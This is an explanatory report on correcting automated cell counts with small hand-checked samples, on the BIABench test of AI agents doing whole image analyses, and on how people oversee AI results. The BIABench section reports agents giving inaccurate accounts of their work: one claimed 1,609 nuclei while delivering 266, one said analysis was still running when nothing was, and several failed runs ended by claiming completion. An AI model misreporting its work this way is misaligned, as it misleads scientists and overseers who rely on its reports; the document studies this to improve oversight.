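If a study has only 60 images, people should probably count them all by hand. But the number of images needed for validation depends mainly on how much the errors vary and how small an effect the laboratory wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the study. Hand counting 100 images would cover half of a 200-image study but only 0.5% of a 20,000-image study. Laboratories can reuse a validation for later studies with the same cells, stain and microscope, with a smaller check each time. The hand counts can also help correct the model's bias.

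Another way to save labor is to have people check the cases in which the model is least certain. This works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. In *How To Make Your Cell Tracker Say "I dunno!"*, Paul, Seiffarth and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of programs that follow cells from one image to the next. Standard programs tended to be overconfident, especially when the gaps between images were long, but their confidence was still related to how well they performed. A simple adjustment greatly improved the calibration but required some correctly tracked cells to learn from.

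Checking only the cases a model is uncertain about would miss its confident mistakes. These checks also can't estimate the overall error rate on their own, because uncertain cases aren't typical of the rest. A laboratory could check uncertain cases to find and fix errors, and check a separate random sample to estimate how many remain.

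## Can a small hand-checked sample correct the model's number?

If a laboratory has counted a random sample of its images by hand to test a model, it can use the same counts to correct the model's result. It runs the model on every image, subtracts the model's count from the hand count for each image in the sample, and adds the average difference to the model's average over all the images. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for any machine learning model.

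### Correcting an average

Suppose the model counts the cells in *N* images, and people count the cells in a random sample of *n* images. Then:

corrected mean = model's mean over all images + mean of (hand count − model's count) in the checked images

standard error = √(variance of the model's counts / *N* + variance of the differences / *n*)

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate.

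For example, a model counts an average of 80 cells per image in 1,000 images, with a standard deviation of 20. In 50 random images, the hand counts are on average 12 cells higher than the model's, and these differences have a standard deviation of 10. The corrected mean is 92, with a standard error of √(20²/1,000 + 10²/50), or about 1.55.

The laboratory could also ignore the model and average its 50 hand counts. If the differences are unrelated to the model's counts, the hand counts have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22, which gives a standard error of 3.2.

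| Method | Expected result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 1,000 images | 80 | ± 1.2 |
| Hand counts alone, 50 images | 92 | ± 6.2 |
| Model corrected with 50 hand counts | 92 | ± 3.0 |

The uncorrected model has the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The corrected mean is more precise than the hand counts alone because the 50 images are used only to estimate the model's error, which varies less from image to image than the number of cells does. Without the model, the laboratory would need about 208 hand counts to get the same precision.

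Further improvement has to come mostly from counting more images by hand. Running the model on 100,000 images instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only from ±3.0 to ±2.8, while raising the number of hand counts from 50 to 156 would narrow it to ±2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning this kind of study. The simple formula assumes that images are independent, so a laboratory with many images from each of a few dishes has to calculate the uncertainty from the variation between dishes.

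### How much work it saves

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data for which they already had the right answers. They hid most of the answers, then measured how many they had to reveal to establish a particular finding.

| Finding | Labels needed with the model | Labels needed without it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins' flexible regions have more chemical modifications | 316 | 799 | 60% |
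| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Part of the Amazon forest has disappeared | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Income rises with age by more than a set amount | 177 | 282 | 37% |
| Private health insurance rises with income by more than a set amount | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Median activity of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 | 15% |

The savings are smaller than the 76% in the cell-counting example, which assumed a model that follows the hand counts closely. But in each of these tests, an interval based on the model's predictions alone missed the true value.

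In an outside analysis, *Revisiting inference after prediction*, Motwani and Witten (2023) showed that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, however bad the model is. An earlier correction, from 2020, worked only under conditions that rarely hold in practice.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) equates the PPI formula for a mean with the difference estimator, a standard survey sampling tool much older than the name PPI. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also acknowledged this connection, and they extended the idea to medians, regression and other kinds of analysis.

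### When the model makes the estimate less precise

A bad model can add noise to the corrected mean, though it doesn't bias it. If the model's counts and the hand counts are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 20, their differences have a standard deviation of 28. Correcting the model with 50 hand counts then gives an interval of about ±8, compared with ±5.5 from the hand counts alone.

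Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the condition for an improvement when people have checked only a small share of the images. The variance of the model's counts must be less than twice their covariance with the hand counts. If both sets of counts have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

A later version, PPI++, gives the model a weight, λ:

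corrected mean = mean hand count + λ × (model's mean over all images − model's mean over the checked images)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the hand labels. The software estimates the best λ from the checked images. The PPI++ paper states that this method always improves on hand labels alone, but its proof applies only to large numbers of labels.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ helps only when the correlation between the model's counts and the hand counts exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of hand counts. This assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the model has processed a practically unlimited number of images. The threshold is 0.35 for 10 hand counts and 0.14 for 50, and a usable cell counter should easily exceed both.

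They also found that using the same few checked images to choose the weight and to calculate the mean can make the interval too narrow, a problem that may matter more to a laboratory than their other finding. The remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the checked images, calculate the mean on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

A model may also be informative for some images and useless for others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) shows that leaving out the less useful predictions can give a more precise estimate than using them all. A laboratory whose model works well only on sparse images could therefore correct sparse and crowded images separately, with a different weight for each.

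### Letting the software choose what people check

If cells are rare, most randomly chosen images contain none, and checking those by hand wastes time. Microscopists had a solution before prediction-powered inference existed. *The Automatic Proportionator Estimator Is Highly Efficient for Estimation of Total Number* (Boyce and Gundersen, 2018) describes software that divides tissue images into tiles and measures how much stain each contains. The software then picks tiles at random, giving those with more stain a higher chance of selection. In the paper's illustration, a person counts cells in only 66 of about 5,000 tiles.

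The software corrects for the uneven selection by dividing each count by the tile's chance of selection. If a tile has a 4.96% chance and contains two cells, it contributes 2/0.0496, or about 40 cells, to the estimated total. False staining makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, the software never selects a tile with no detected stain, so the estimate would leave out any cells there.

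*DISCount* (2023) applies a similar idea to large image collections, using a trained detector to choose which images people examine. This gave much more accurate totals for the same amount of human work. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) continues this line of research.

### Correcting the share of a cell type

When the result is a fraction, such as the share of cells that are dividing, a laboratory can also correct it by solving the misclassification formula for the true fraction, *p*. This gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical tests:

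*p* = (measured fraction + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, a model with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity measured 2.93% for a cell type that made up 1% of cells. The formula gives (0.0293 − 0.02)/0.93 = 0.01, which is the true proportion.

False positives account for most of the measured 2.93%, so a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the corrected fraction. The table shows this fraction for different assumed specificities.

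| Assumed specificity | Rare type, measured at 2.93% | Common type, measured at 48.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | −0.1% | 49.5% |
| 98% (correct) | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 50.5% |

If a laboratory estimated the specificity from 200 hand-labeled cells of other types, the 95% interval would be about ±2 percentage points, wider than the range in the table. To estimate the rare fraction to within 0.2 points, the laboratory would need to label about 21,000 such cells.

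Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. About 80% of the variance came from uncertainty in the test's specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

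The result can even be negative if the measured fraction is lower than the false-positive rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative results with zero. This avoids impossible values but makes the average over many studies too high, because it removes only errors on the low side.

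Adding back the average difference, as the original method does, doesn't solve the problem either. For this rare type, the differences between the model's labels and the hand labels have about twice the variance of the hand labels, so the method would do worse than hand labels alone.

A better plan is to hand-check every cell that the model assigned to the rare type. The model assigned 293 of the 10,000 cells to it, and people would find that 95 of those are real. They could then check 1,000 random cells from the rest. If none of those belonged to the type, then very probably less than 0.3% of the remaining cells do, which puts the true fraction between 0.95% and about 1.25%. The two checks take 1,293 hand labels in total.

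The Rogan–Gladen estimator is more useful when the hand-labeled sample contains the classes in different proportions from the study data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a related method to count plankton in about 330,000 underwater images from 2014, with hand labels from 2013. They assumed that the model's error rates for plankton and for debris had stayed the same between the years. They couldn't simply add back the 2013 difference between the model's count and the hand count, because the proportion of plankton had changed. The uncorrected count was wrong, but the corrected interval contained the true count.

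### When the correction fails

The checked images must be a random sample. If the laboratory in the first example had checked its 50 clearest images, it might have found that the model missed 4 cells per image instead of 12. It would then have reported 84 cells, with an interval that excluded the true 92. Song and colleagues tested this kind of failure on housing prices that a model had predicted from satellite images. They made expensive locations more likely to be in the labeled sample, and every method they tried gave biased results, including an analysis of the labeled locations alone.

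Each experimental condition also needs its own hand-checked sample. Suppose untreated and treated dishes both average 92 cells per image, but treatment makes the cells clump, so the model finds an average of 80 in untreated images and 60 in treated ones. If the laboratory checks only untreated images and adds 12 to both averages, it reports 92 and 72, a false 22% loss. Checking 50 treated images would show that the model misses an average of about 32 cells in each. With 50 checks in each group and the same variation as before, the interval for the difference between the groups would be about ±4 cells. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity separately in each group unless there is good reason to think they are equal.

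The correction estimates what the checkers would have counted if they had looked at every image, so any errors they share with the model remain. *If AI writes the paper, who validates the plankton?*, a comment on automated plankton imaging, reports that experts classified the crustacean *Acartia margalefi* as a different species, *Acartia clausi*, until a biologist formally described it in 1976. Using hand labels from before then to correct a model would have shifted its counts toward the wrong species.

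Finally, the laboratory can't correct a model with the same images it used to train or tune that model. The model usually does better on those images than on the rest, so the correction will be too small and look too certain. When Song and colleagues deliberately made this mistake, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about 50% of the time in the worst cases.

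A laboratory with only one set of labeled images can train on four-fifths of them, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate until it has tested on all of them. This avoids the bias, though in Song and colleagues' tests the resulting intervals were sometimes no narrower than those from the labels alone. With large general-purpose models, the laboratory may not know which images the developers used for training, so checking new, unpublished images is safer.

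### Do laboratories use these methods?

No survey appears to have measured how many laboratories correct their automated cell counts. Song and colleagues list uses of prediction-powered inference in research on obesity, multiple sclerosis and crop yields, but say that the number of competing versions and the technical literature discourage researchers from adopting it. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is simple and almost 50 years old, yet Edwards and colleagues write that epidemiologists still overwhelmingly ignore measurement error, and that the biggest obstacle may be a lack of good information about sensitivity and specificity.

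Ecologists have used related corrections for some time. *Towards Automated Annotation of Benthic Survey Images* used a model's known error rates to correct estimates of what covers the seabed, and reported that this removes bias but makes the estimates more variable. *Prey and predator overlap at the edge of a mesoscale eddy* multiplied the automated count of each plankton type by precision (the share of detections that were right) and divided the result by recall (another name for sensitivity).

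A correction factor from a hand-checked sample works if the mix of types stays the same. In the rare-cell example, it converts 293 detections into the correct count of 100 cells. But if the true number doubled to 200, the model would produce 386 detections, and the same factor would give only 132 cells.

The blog post *Human-machine interface in biological measurements* (2026) describes CSDE, a method that applies prediction-powered inference to gene expression measured from cell outlines. CSDE combines a large automated dataset with a small hand-curated one to estimate how much each gene's expression differs between groups of cells. In spatial transcriptomics, this could reduce the bias from misdrawn outlines, but not the bias from overlapping cells.

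## What happens when an AI agent runs the whole image analysis?

The checks and corrections described so far rely on people to choose the method, mark the test images and compare the results. An AI agent can do most of this from only a folder of images and a description of the experiment. The most detailed evidence of how well this works comes from *BIABench*, a September 2026 test of complete image analyses.

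### Two marks for every attempt

The test has 16 tasks rebuilt from published studies. In each one, the agent gets the study's raw images and a short request in a biologist's words, and has to produce the study's main measurement. In one task, the agent must outline every nucleus and every cell in a dish of human cancer cells with stained nuclei. The request includes no method for drawing the outlines. In another, the agent must follow dividing bacteria through 800 frames of film. Agents had up to four hours per task, and the instructions forbade them to look up the original study.

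The outcome score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the delivered files match the published result. For most outlining tasks it is the Dice score, and for counting tasks it depends on the error in the count. A missing file scores zero.

The process score rates whether the work looks properly done. A language model that can also read images, Claude Sonnet 5, answers yes-or-no questions from a list of 105, such as whether the agent measured brightness on the raw images and whether it chose a method that can separate touching cells. Critical questions have a weight of 3, major ones 2 and minor ones 1:

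process score = total weight of questions passed / total weight of questions the judge could decide

The judge reads the agent's code, report and log, and looks at up to eight of its figures, but never sees the reference outlines. It is in much the same position as a careful supervisor who has the full record of an analysis but doesn't know the right answer.

An agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its code and returns the results. The team first ran six agents three times on each task, all with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek Harness are general-purpose coding agents, while Biomni, Agentic-J and CopilotJ are specialized for biology.

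| Agent | Average outcome | Average process score | Outcome, 2D tasks | Outcome, 3D tasks | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.44 | $4.75 |
| Codex | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.39 | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.42 | $0.67 |
| Biomni | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.34 | $0.51 |
| Agentic-J | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.35 | $3.01 |
| CopilotJ | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.38 | $0.38 |

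Agentic-J had the highest process score and the second-lowest outcome score. Specializing in biology gave no overall advantage, since a general-purpose agent had or tied for the best outcome score on 14 of the 16 tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to some of the biology agents, because their developers expected a person to work alongside the agent.

Each task has its own scoring rule, so an average outcome of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of the results were right. In one task, the agent has to determine whether a coronavirus protein gathers at the Golgi apparatus, a compartment that packages proteins, as infection progresses. It earns 70% of the score for matching the original study on which of three comparisons show significant differences, and 30% for getting the directions of the differences right. When the team later tried other models, five of seven combinations of model and harness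 scored 0.77 on this task, which is what an agent would get for the right directions and two of the three significance results (0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3). Despite that fairly high score, a biologist relying on the analysis would probably have drawn one wrong conclusion out of three.

### Routine images and harder ones

The best agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on three routine two-dimensional tasks: outlining human cancer cells, counting neural progenitor cells, and measuring how much of the protein NF-κB moves into the nucleus after an inflammatory signal. No agent scored below 0.56 on any of the three.

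Two of these tasks were easier than they sound. The 21 images in the counting task have at most 141 cells each, while some images in the dataset they came from, by Mohammed and colleagues, have more than 2,000. The task therefore mostly avoids the crowded images on which counting models do worst. The NF-κB task has no reference values. It is scored on whether the measured ratio of nuclear to cytoplasmic protein rises with the dose, agrees between repeated wells and differs between treated and untreated cells, so an agent whose ratios were all 20% too low could get full marks.

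None of the six agents scored above 0.19 on a task where they had to follow nuclear pores, the channels in the wall of the nucleus, as they re-form after a cell divides. None scored above 0.05 on a task where they had to count bright protein spots in three-dimensional images of nuclei.

The team then swapped in other models. The table shows how three of them did on seven tasks when they ran in DeepSeek Harness.

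| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-κB movement | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Nuclei in stained tissue | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Cell counting | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Zebrafish cells in 3D | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Bacteria tracked over time | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Nuclear pores in 3D over time | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Protein spots in 3D | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

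The agents did well on some three-dimensional and time-lapse tasks, so extra dimensions alone don't explain the failures. A stronger model wasn't better at every task. V4-Flash, which cost about 9 cents per run, counted cells more accurately than Opus 5 at $4.53, though the Opus 5 figure comes from fewer than three runs. The team also tested GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and no combination of model and harness beat 0.25 on the pores or 0.10 on the spots.

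Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. An image-analysis expert wrote a detailed protocol for each task, with suggested software and settings, and the team gave the protocols to two of the models. The average outcome rose by 0.01 or less, but scores on individual tasks changed a lot. V4-Flash's score rose from 0.32 to 0.94 on bacterial tracking and fell from 0.83 to 0.42 on cell counting.

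### Running the same agent again

Unlike conventional software, an agent may give a different answer when it repeats a task, because a language model generates text partly at random and an early difference can lead to a different analysis. In 40% of agent-task pairs, the best and worst of three repeated runs differed by more than 0.2. Variation between repeated runs was six times as large as variation between agents.

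When the team compared only each agent's best run on each task, five of the six agents were within 0.04 of one another. Their worst runs differed by 0.18. So the agents differed mainly in how often they failed, rather than in how well they could do. But a laboratory with a new question has no reference for identifying the best run. If it picks the run with the most believable answer, its expectations will influence the result.

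Running time doesn't identify the best run. When three runs of the same agent on the same task gave clearly different scores, the longest run was the best in 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than the one third expected by chance. Runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least 0.5. This difference probably reflects the tasks, since time and outcome were almost unrelated within a single task.

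### Good marks for wrong results

A supervisor who can't check an agent's answer can probably tell little about it from how well the agent worked. Across all 282 scored runs of the six agents, the correlation between process and outcome scores was 0.29, so the process score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Without the runs whose outcome score was close to zero, the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1%.

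The judge gave almost no run a process score below 0.5, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The calculation also combines easy and hard tasks, which could hide a stronger relation within individual tasks. But the narrow range is also a practical problem, because a supervisor can't use the score to pick out bad analyses if nearly every analysis scores well.

The AI judge was also fairly lenient. A cell biologist on the team answered the same questions for 20 runs without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge passed 27% of the items the biologist marked as failed. It passed half of those about the choice and use of tools, often because it relied on the agent's own description of what it had done.

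A stricter judge might not have helped. The biologist's process marks didn't predict the outcome either, with a correlation of −0.03. The 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.31, so 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest positive relation like the one in the full set. The individual cases are more convincing, because the biologist gave process marks of 0.74 to 0.82 to the five runs with outcomes below 0.1.

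The questions may explain part of this. An agent passes the question about touching cells if it chose a method that can separate them, even if that method failed on these images. By the biologist's marks, runs failed only 4% of the critical questions, so these questions could hardly distinguish good runs from bad ones. Scores on the critical questions alone had a correlation of 0.08 with the outcome, and scores on only those specific to the task had a correlation of 0.02.

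File delivery and completion messages also did little to identify failed runs. Of the 282 runs, 278 delivered at least one of the required files. Claude Code, Codex and Biomni together had 11 runs that delivered files but scored below 0.1, and 10 of those ended with a message claiming that the work was complete.

### Three analyses that looked sound

*BIABench* describes three failed runs in detail. Two come from the task with the protein spots. The cells in that study make either the unmutated form or one of two mutant forms of a protein found in a type of brain tumor. The protein gathers into droplets in the nucleus, which appear as bright spots, and researchers count the spots per nucleus to see whether a mutation interferes with droplet formation. The agent has to find the nuclei in 27 three-dimensional images and count the spots in each nucleus.

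In the first run, CopilotJ reported that it had analyzed all 27 images and measured 1,609 nuclei, the same number its final check had printed. But the table it delivered had only 266 nuclei, because the check had counted an earlier version of the data and nothing compared that version with the final file.

| | Reference | CopilotJ's table |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclei | 2,062 | 266 |
| Spots per nucleus, unmutated protein | 36 | 94 |
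| Spots per nucleus, first mutant | 23 | 199 |
| Spots per nucleus, second mutant | 12 | 29 |

The first mutation reduces the number of spots by about a third in the reference but more than doubles it in CopilotJ's table, which reverses the biological conclusion. The nuclei in the table were so few and so large that the software must have merged many neighboring ones. CopilotJ had saved a picture of its outlines for every image but never looked at these pictures, which would have shown the mergers. The run got a process score of 0.71 and an outcome score of 0.00.

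Codex took a more standard approach to the same task. It found the nuclei with Cellpose, smoothed the images, looked for bright peaks, and accepted a spot if it was bright enough and within certain size limits. It delivered tables, pictures of the outlines and a description of its methods. It put the three forms of the protein in the right order, and its counts for each image correlated with the reference at 0.85.

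But Codex found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus for the unmutated protein, while the reference has 36. It had accepted isolated droplets and discarded the dense clusters that contain most of the spots, and it never checked its brightness and size limits against the images. It also got the comparison between groups wrong, reporting about 91% fewer spots for the second mutant than for the unmutated protein, whereas the reference counts fall by two-thirds. Its process score was 0.87 and its outcome score was 0.02. For this task, the judge had the scoring program's accuracy figures, but most of its questions concerned the procedure.

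The third failure was on the NF-κB task, one of the easy ones. In about three minutes, DeepSeek Harness wrote a complete 211-line program and made a preview image. It then ended its turn with the message "Analysis is still running across all 96 wells. I'll continue automatically". Nothing was running, because an agent can't work after its final turn. The required table never appeared. The judge read the program, found the method sound and gave a process score of 0.80. This failure is less dangerous than the other two, since anyone who looked for the table would notice it was missing.

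Agents sometimes report their own failures. *Agentic-J* (2026), the paper that introduced that agent, describes a test in which it had to identify the dying parasites among 45. It classified 89% of them correctly and never mistook a healthy parasite for a dying one, but it found only half of the dying ones. These figures imply that 10 were dying and the agent found five, so it would have reported that 11% of the parasites were dying when the true share was 22%. But the agent recorded that it couldn't match about half of the stained parasites to a nucleus, and it suggested possible causes, such as a distance limit that was too strict.

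### A check that almost no run made

A camera can record brightness only up to a maximum, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. Any pixel brighter than that is recorded as 255 and is called saturated. Suppose a treatment doubles a cell's true brightness from 200 to 400. The image will show 200 and 255, so the measured increase is 28% instead of 100%. The result looks plausible, and outlining the cell more accurately wouldn't correct it.

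In 17 of the 20 runs, the biologist could tell whether the agent had checked for saturated pixels before measuring, and in 16 of those it had not. In eight runs, the biologist could judge whether the agent had excluded such pixels from its brightness measurements, and it had not excluded them in any of the eight. These omissions matter only if the images contain saturated pixels, but an analyst can't know that without checking.

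Agents also tended to choose settings without testing them. In 12 of 16 runs, the agent used no numerical measure to pick its settings, and in 13 of 19 it used fixed values instead of estimating them from the images. Codex's limits for the protein spots are an example of the problems this can cause.

### Agents in other kinds of biology

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 published studies, most of which measured gene activity. Each agent got the raw data, a research question and instructions on which methods to use, and had to reproduce the study's data files, 138 in total. The team ran 13 models at their highest reasoning settings. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced an average of 48% of the files per study. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

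This score may understate how many of the files were usable. A file passed if its match with the published one scored at least 0.8. The team chose that threshold because it was the average score of the files that experts had judged to preserve the original meaning. Some of those files must have scored below the average, so they would have failed. Claude Opus 5 also lost points on three studies because it formatted some files incorrectly, which is inconvenient but not a scientific error.

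Koch and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that early errors accumulate over a long analysis. Across all the models, 30% of the files that came directly from the raw data passed, compared with 44% of those one step later and 24% of those further along.

A language model also listed each run's faults, such as stopping too early or repeating the same failed step. Its input included a summary of the grades, which showed which runs had gone badly. Models whose runs had more listed faults scored much lower, but this doesn't show that reviewing an agent's work without the grades can reveal whether its answer is right.

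*BiomniBench* (2026) instead scores only the process. It has 100 data-analysis tasks, each with a checklist that an author of the original study or another expert helped write. The paper argues that an agent can reach a right answer by luck or from memory, and that a test may mark a valid analysis as wrong because it differs from the published one. The agents it tested reliably based their claims on real sources but often fell short in choosing methods and interpreting the biology. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni*, the best published score is 73.3 out of 100, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

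Both objections are reasonable, but the second is weaker for images. Different methods for outlining nuclei should still outline the same nuclei, so a test can compare their results with one reference. The run with the thirtyfold undercount also shows that a high process score doesn't guarantee an accurate measurement.

The best evidence for process marks comes from a test on single-cell data. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that runs with the right final answer had an average process score of 75.9%, compared with 58.7% for runs with the wrong one. Even among the top tenth of runs by process score, many had the wrong answer. *scBench-Long* (2026), the paper on the same test, reports that each task had its own checklist, written after the result had been reproduced and agents' errors had been observed. Someone using an agent on a new question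 wouldn't have such a checklist, because nobody would yet know which steps were difficult.

### How far the results can be trusted

*BIABench* has only 16 tasks, and an agent's scores typically vary between tasks by about 0.25. A different selection of 16 could easily shift an agent's average by 0.06, so the exact ranking is unreliable. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), a study of agents that operate microscopes, similarly found no evidence that its ranking would hold for new tasks. The large difference in scores between the routine tasks and the two hardest ones is much more reliable, because it appeared with every agent and model.

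All the models ran at medium reasoning effort and might do better at a higher setting. They are also no longer the newest. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), the online ranking for the gene-activity test, shows modest progress since August. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 52%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 50% and GPT-6 Astra with 49%. On a different set of biology data problems, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in November with 81%. Neither test involves measuring images. These newer models may well do better on the hard image tasks, but no published image-analysis results include them.

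The team behind the image test helped develop Agentic-J, but it came fifth of six, so there is little sign that their involvement skewed the ranking. The human marks for process are weaker evidence because they came from one expert, who also co-wrote the paper.

The test also treats published results as the truth. The reference figure of 36 protein spots per nucleus is a count by another program, PunctaTools. Published outlines can also be biased. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes wrong reference answers in BixBench, an earlier test of data analysis. After Phylo selected 50 questions and corrected or clarified them where needed, its own agent's score rose from 52% to 89%. Phylo had an interest in that result, and the 50 questions may have been easier than the rest, but three competing agents also improved by at least 22 points.

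The team also didn't measure how well people do. It assumes that experts could get nearly perfect scores, which seems too optimistic for outlining tasks because the two experts in the jaw study agreed with each other at a Dice score of only 0.83. On Phylo's first 15 process-scored tasks, which didn't involve this kind of outlining, senior pharmaceutical scientists averaged 68.5 out of 100 and Phylo's agent scored 65.

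A flawed reference could change the size of many of these errors, but it can't explain why a report gave 1,609 nuclei when the accompanying table listed 266.

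## How can people oversee AI research assistants whose results they rarely check?

Anyone who counted the rows in CopilotJ's table would have seen that it was missing 1,343 of the nuclei in its report. The check takes seconds, but someone has to think to do it. Even people who do look at an AI's work can accept a wrong answer when the evidence against it is in front of them.

### Do people overrule an AI that is wrong?

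Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels that supposedly came from an AI described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as much less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw immediately whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

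In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect on recovery.

| | Drug worked equally well for both groups | Drug did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
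| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The false labels made a difference of about 20 points in the ratings. They may have done so partly by changing what the physicians saw, because a physician who rarely gives the drug to one group sees few of its patients recover on it. A laboratory that opens only the images its software flags as doubtful has a similar problem.

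It is harder to attribute the high ratings for the useless drug to the AI, because no group worked without labels and people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so it was reasonable to rely on the labels at first. They still relied on them after 60 patients, which was less reasonable.

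*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task closer to image analysis. Volunteers looked at simulated tissue images and judged whether most of the cells were dark or light. In the third experiment, with 243 people, a simulated AI gave wrong advice on every image with 60% dark cells and right advice on all the others. On the images with wrong advice, the error rate was 4% for people who worked alone and 35% for people who saw the advice. For people who were also warned that AI can be wrong, it was 32%, which was not significantly lower.

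More than 80% of the people who saw the advice said they had noticed errors in it. They estimated the AI's error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%, but still followed many of its mistakes. Good advice helped on images with 40% dark cells, where people made errors 3% to 5% of the time with the AI and 13% of the time without it.

The effect partly persisted after the AI was switched off. People who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24% of the images with 60% dark cells, while people who had always worked alone misjudged 6%. A laboratory should therefore be careful about asking people who have spent weeks looking at a model's outlines to draw the reference outlines used to test that model.

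Experience seems to offer some protection. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a diagnostic task in which physicians stayed just as accurate when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the bad advice more. In a study of 257 medical students by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points overall, but they made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

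These results are compatible with the first experiments, because knowing about real diseases helps little with an invented one. Similarly, a biologist may immediately spot a badly outlined neuron but accept a faulty statistical correction from the same agent.

### How much do scientists check?

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 written accounts by researchers, nearly all in the United States. Each researcher described one programming task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

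| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

Running the code is a good way to find crashes, but silent errors don't cause any. Comparing the output with a known result is much more likely to expose them, but only about one account in 13 mentioned doing this. The real share may be somewhat higher, because people described their checks in their own words and may have left some out. Many of the tasks, such as changing the colors in a chart, also needed little checking.

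Researchers' confidence in their own checking was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves than to which checks they reported. The relationship with reported checks was not reliable. A supervisor therefore learns little from hearing that someone is sure the analysis is fine, and it is more useful to ask what the person compared it with.

The survey took place in summer 2025, when most of these researchers used ChatGPT for individual tasks. An agent that runs the whole analysis leaves much more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this problem at a software company that had set out to double its developers' output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests (proposed code changes).

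Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

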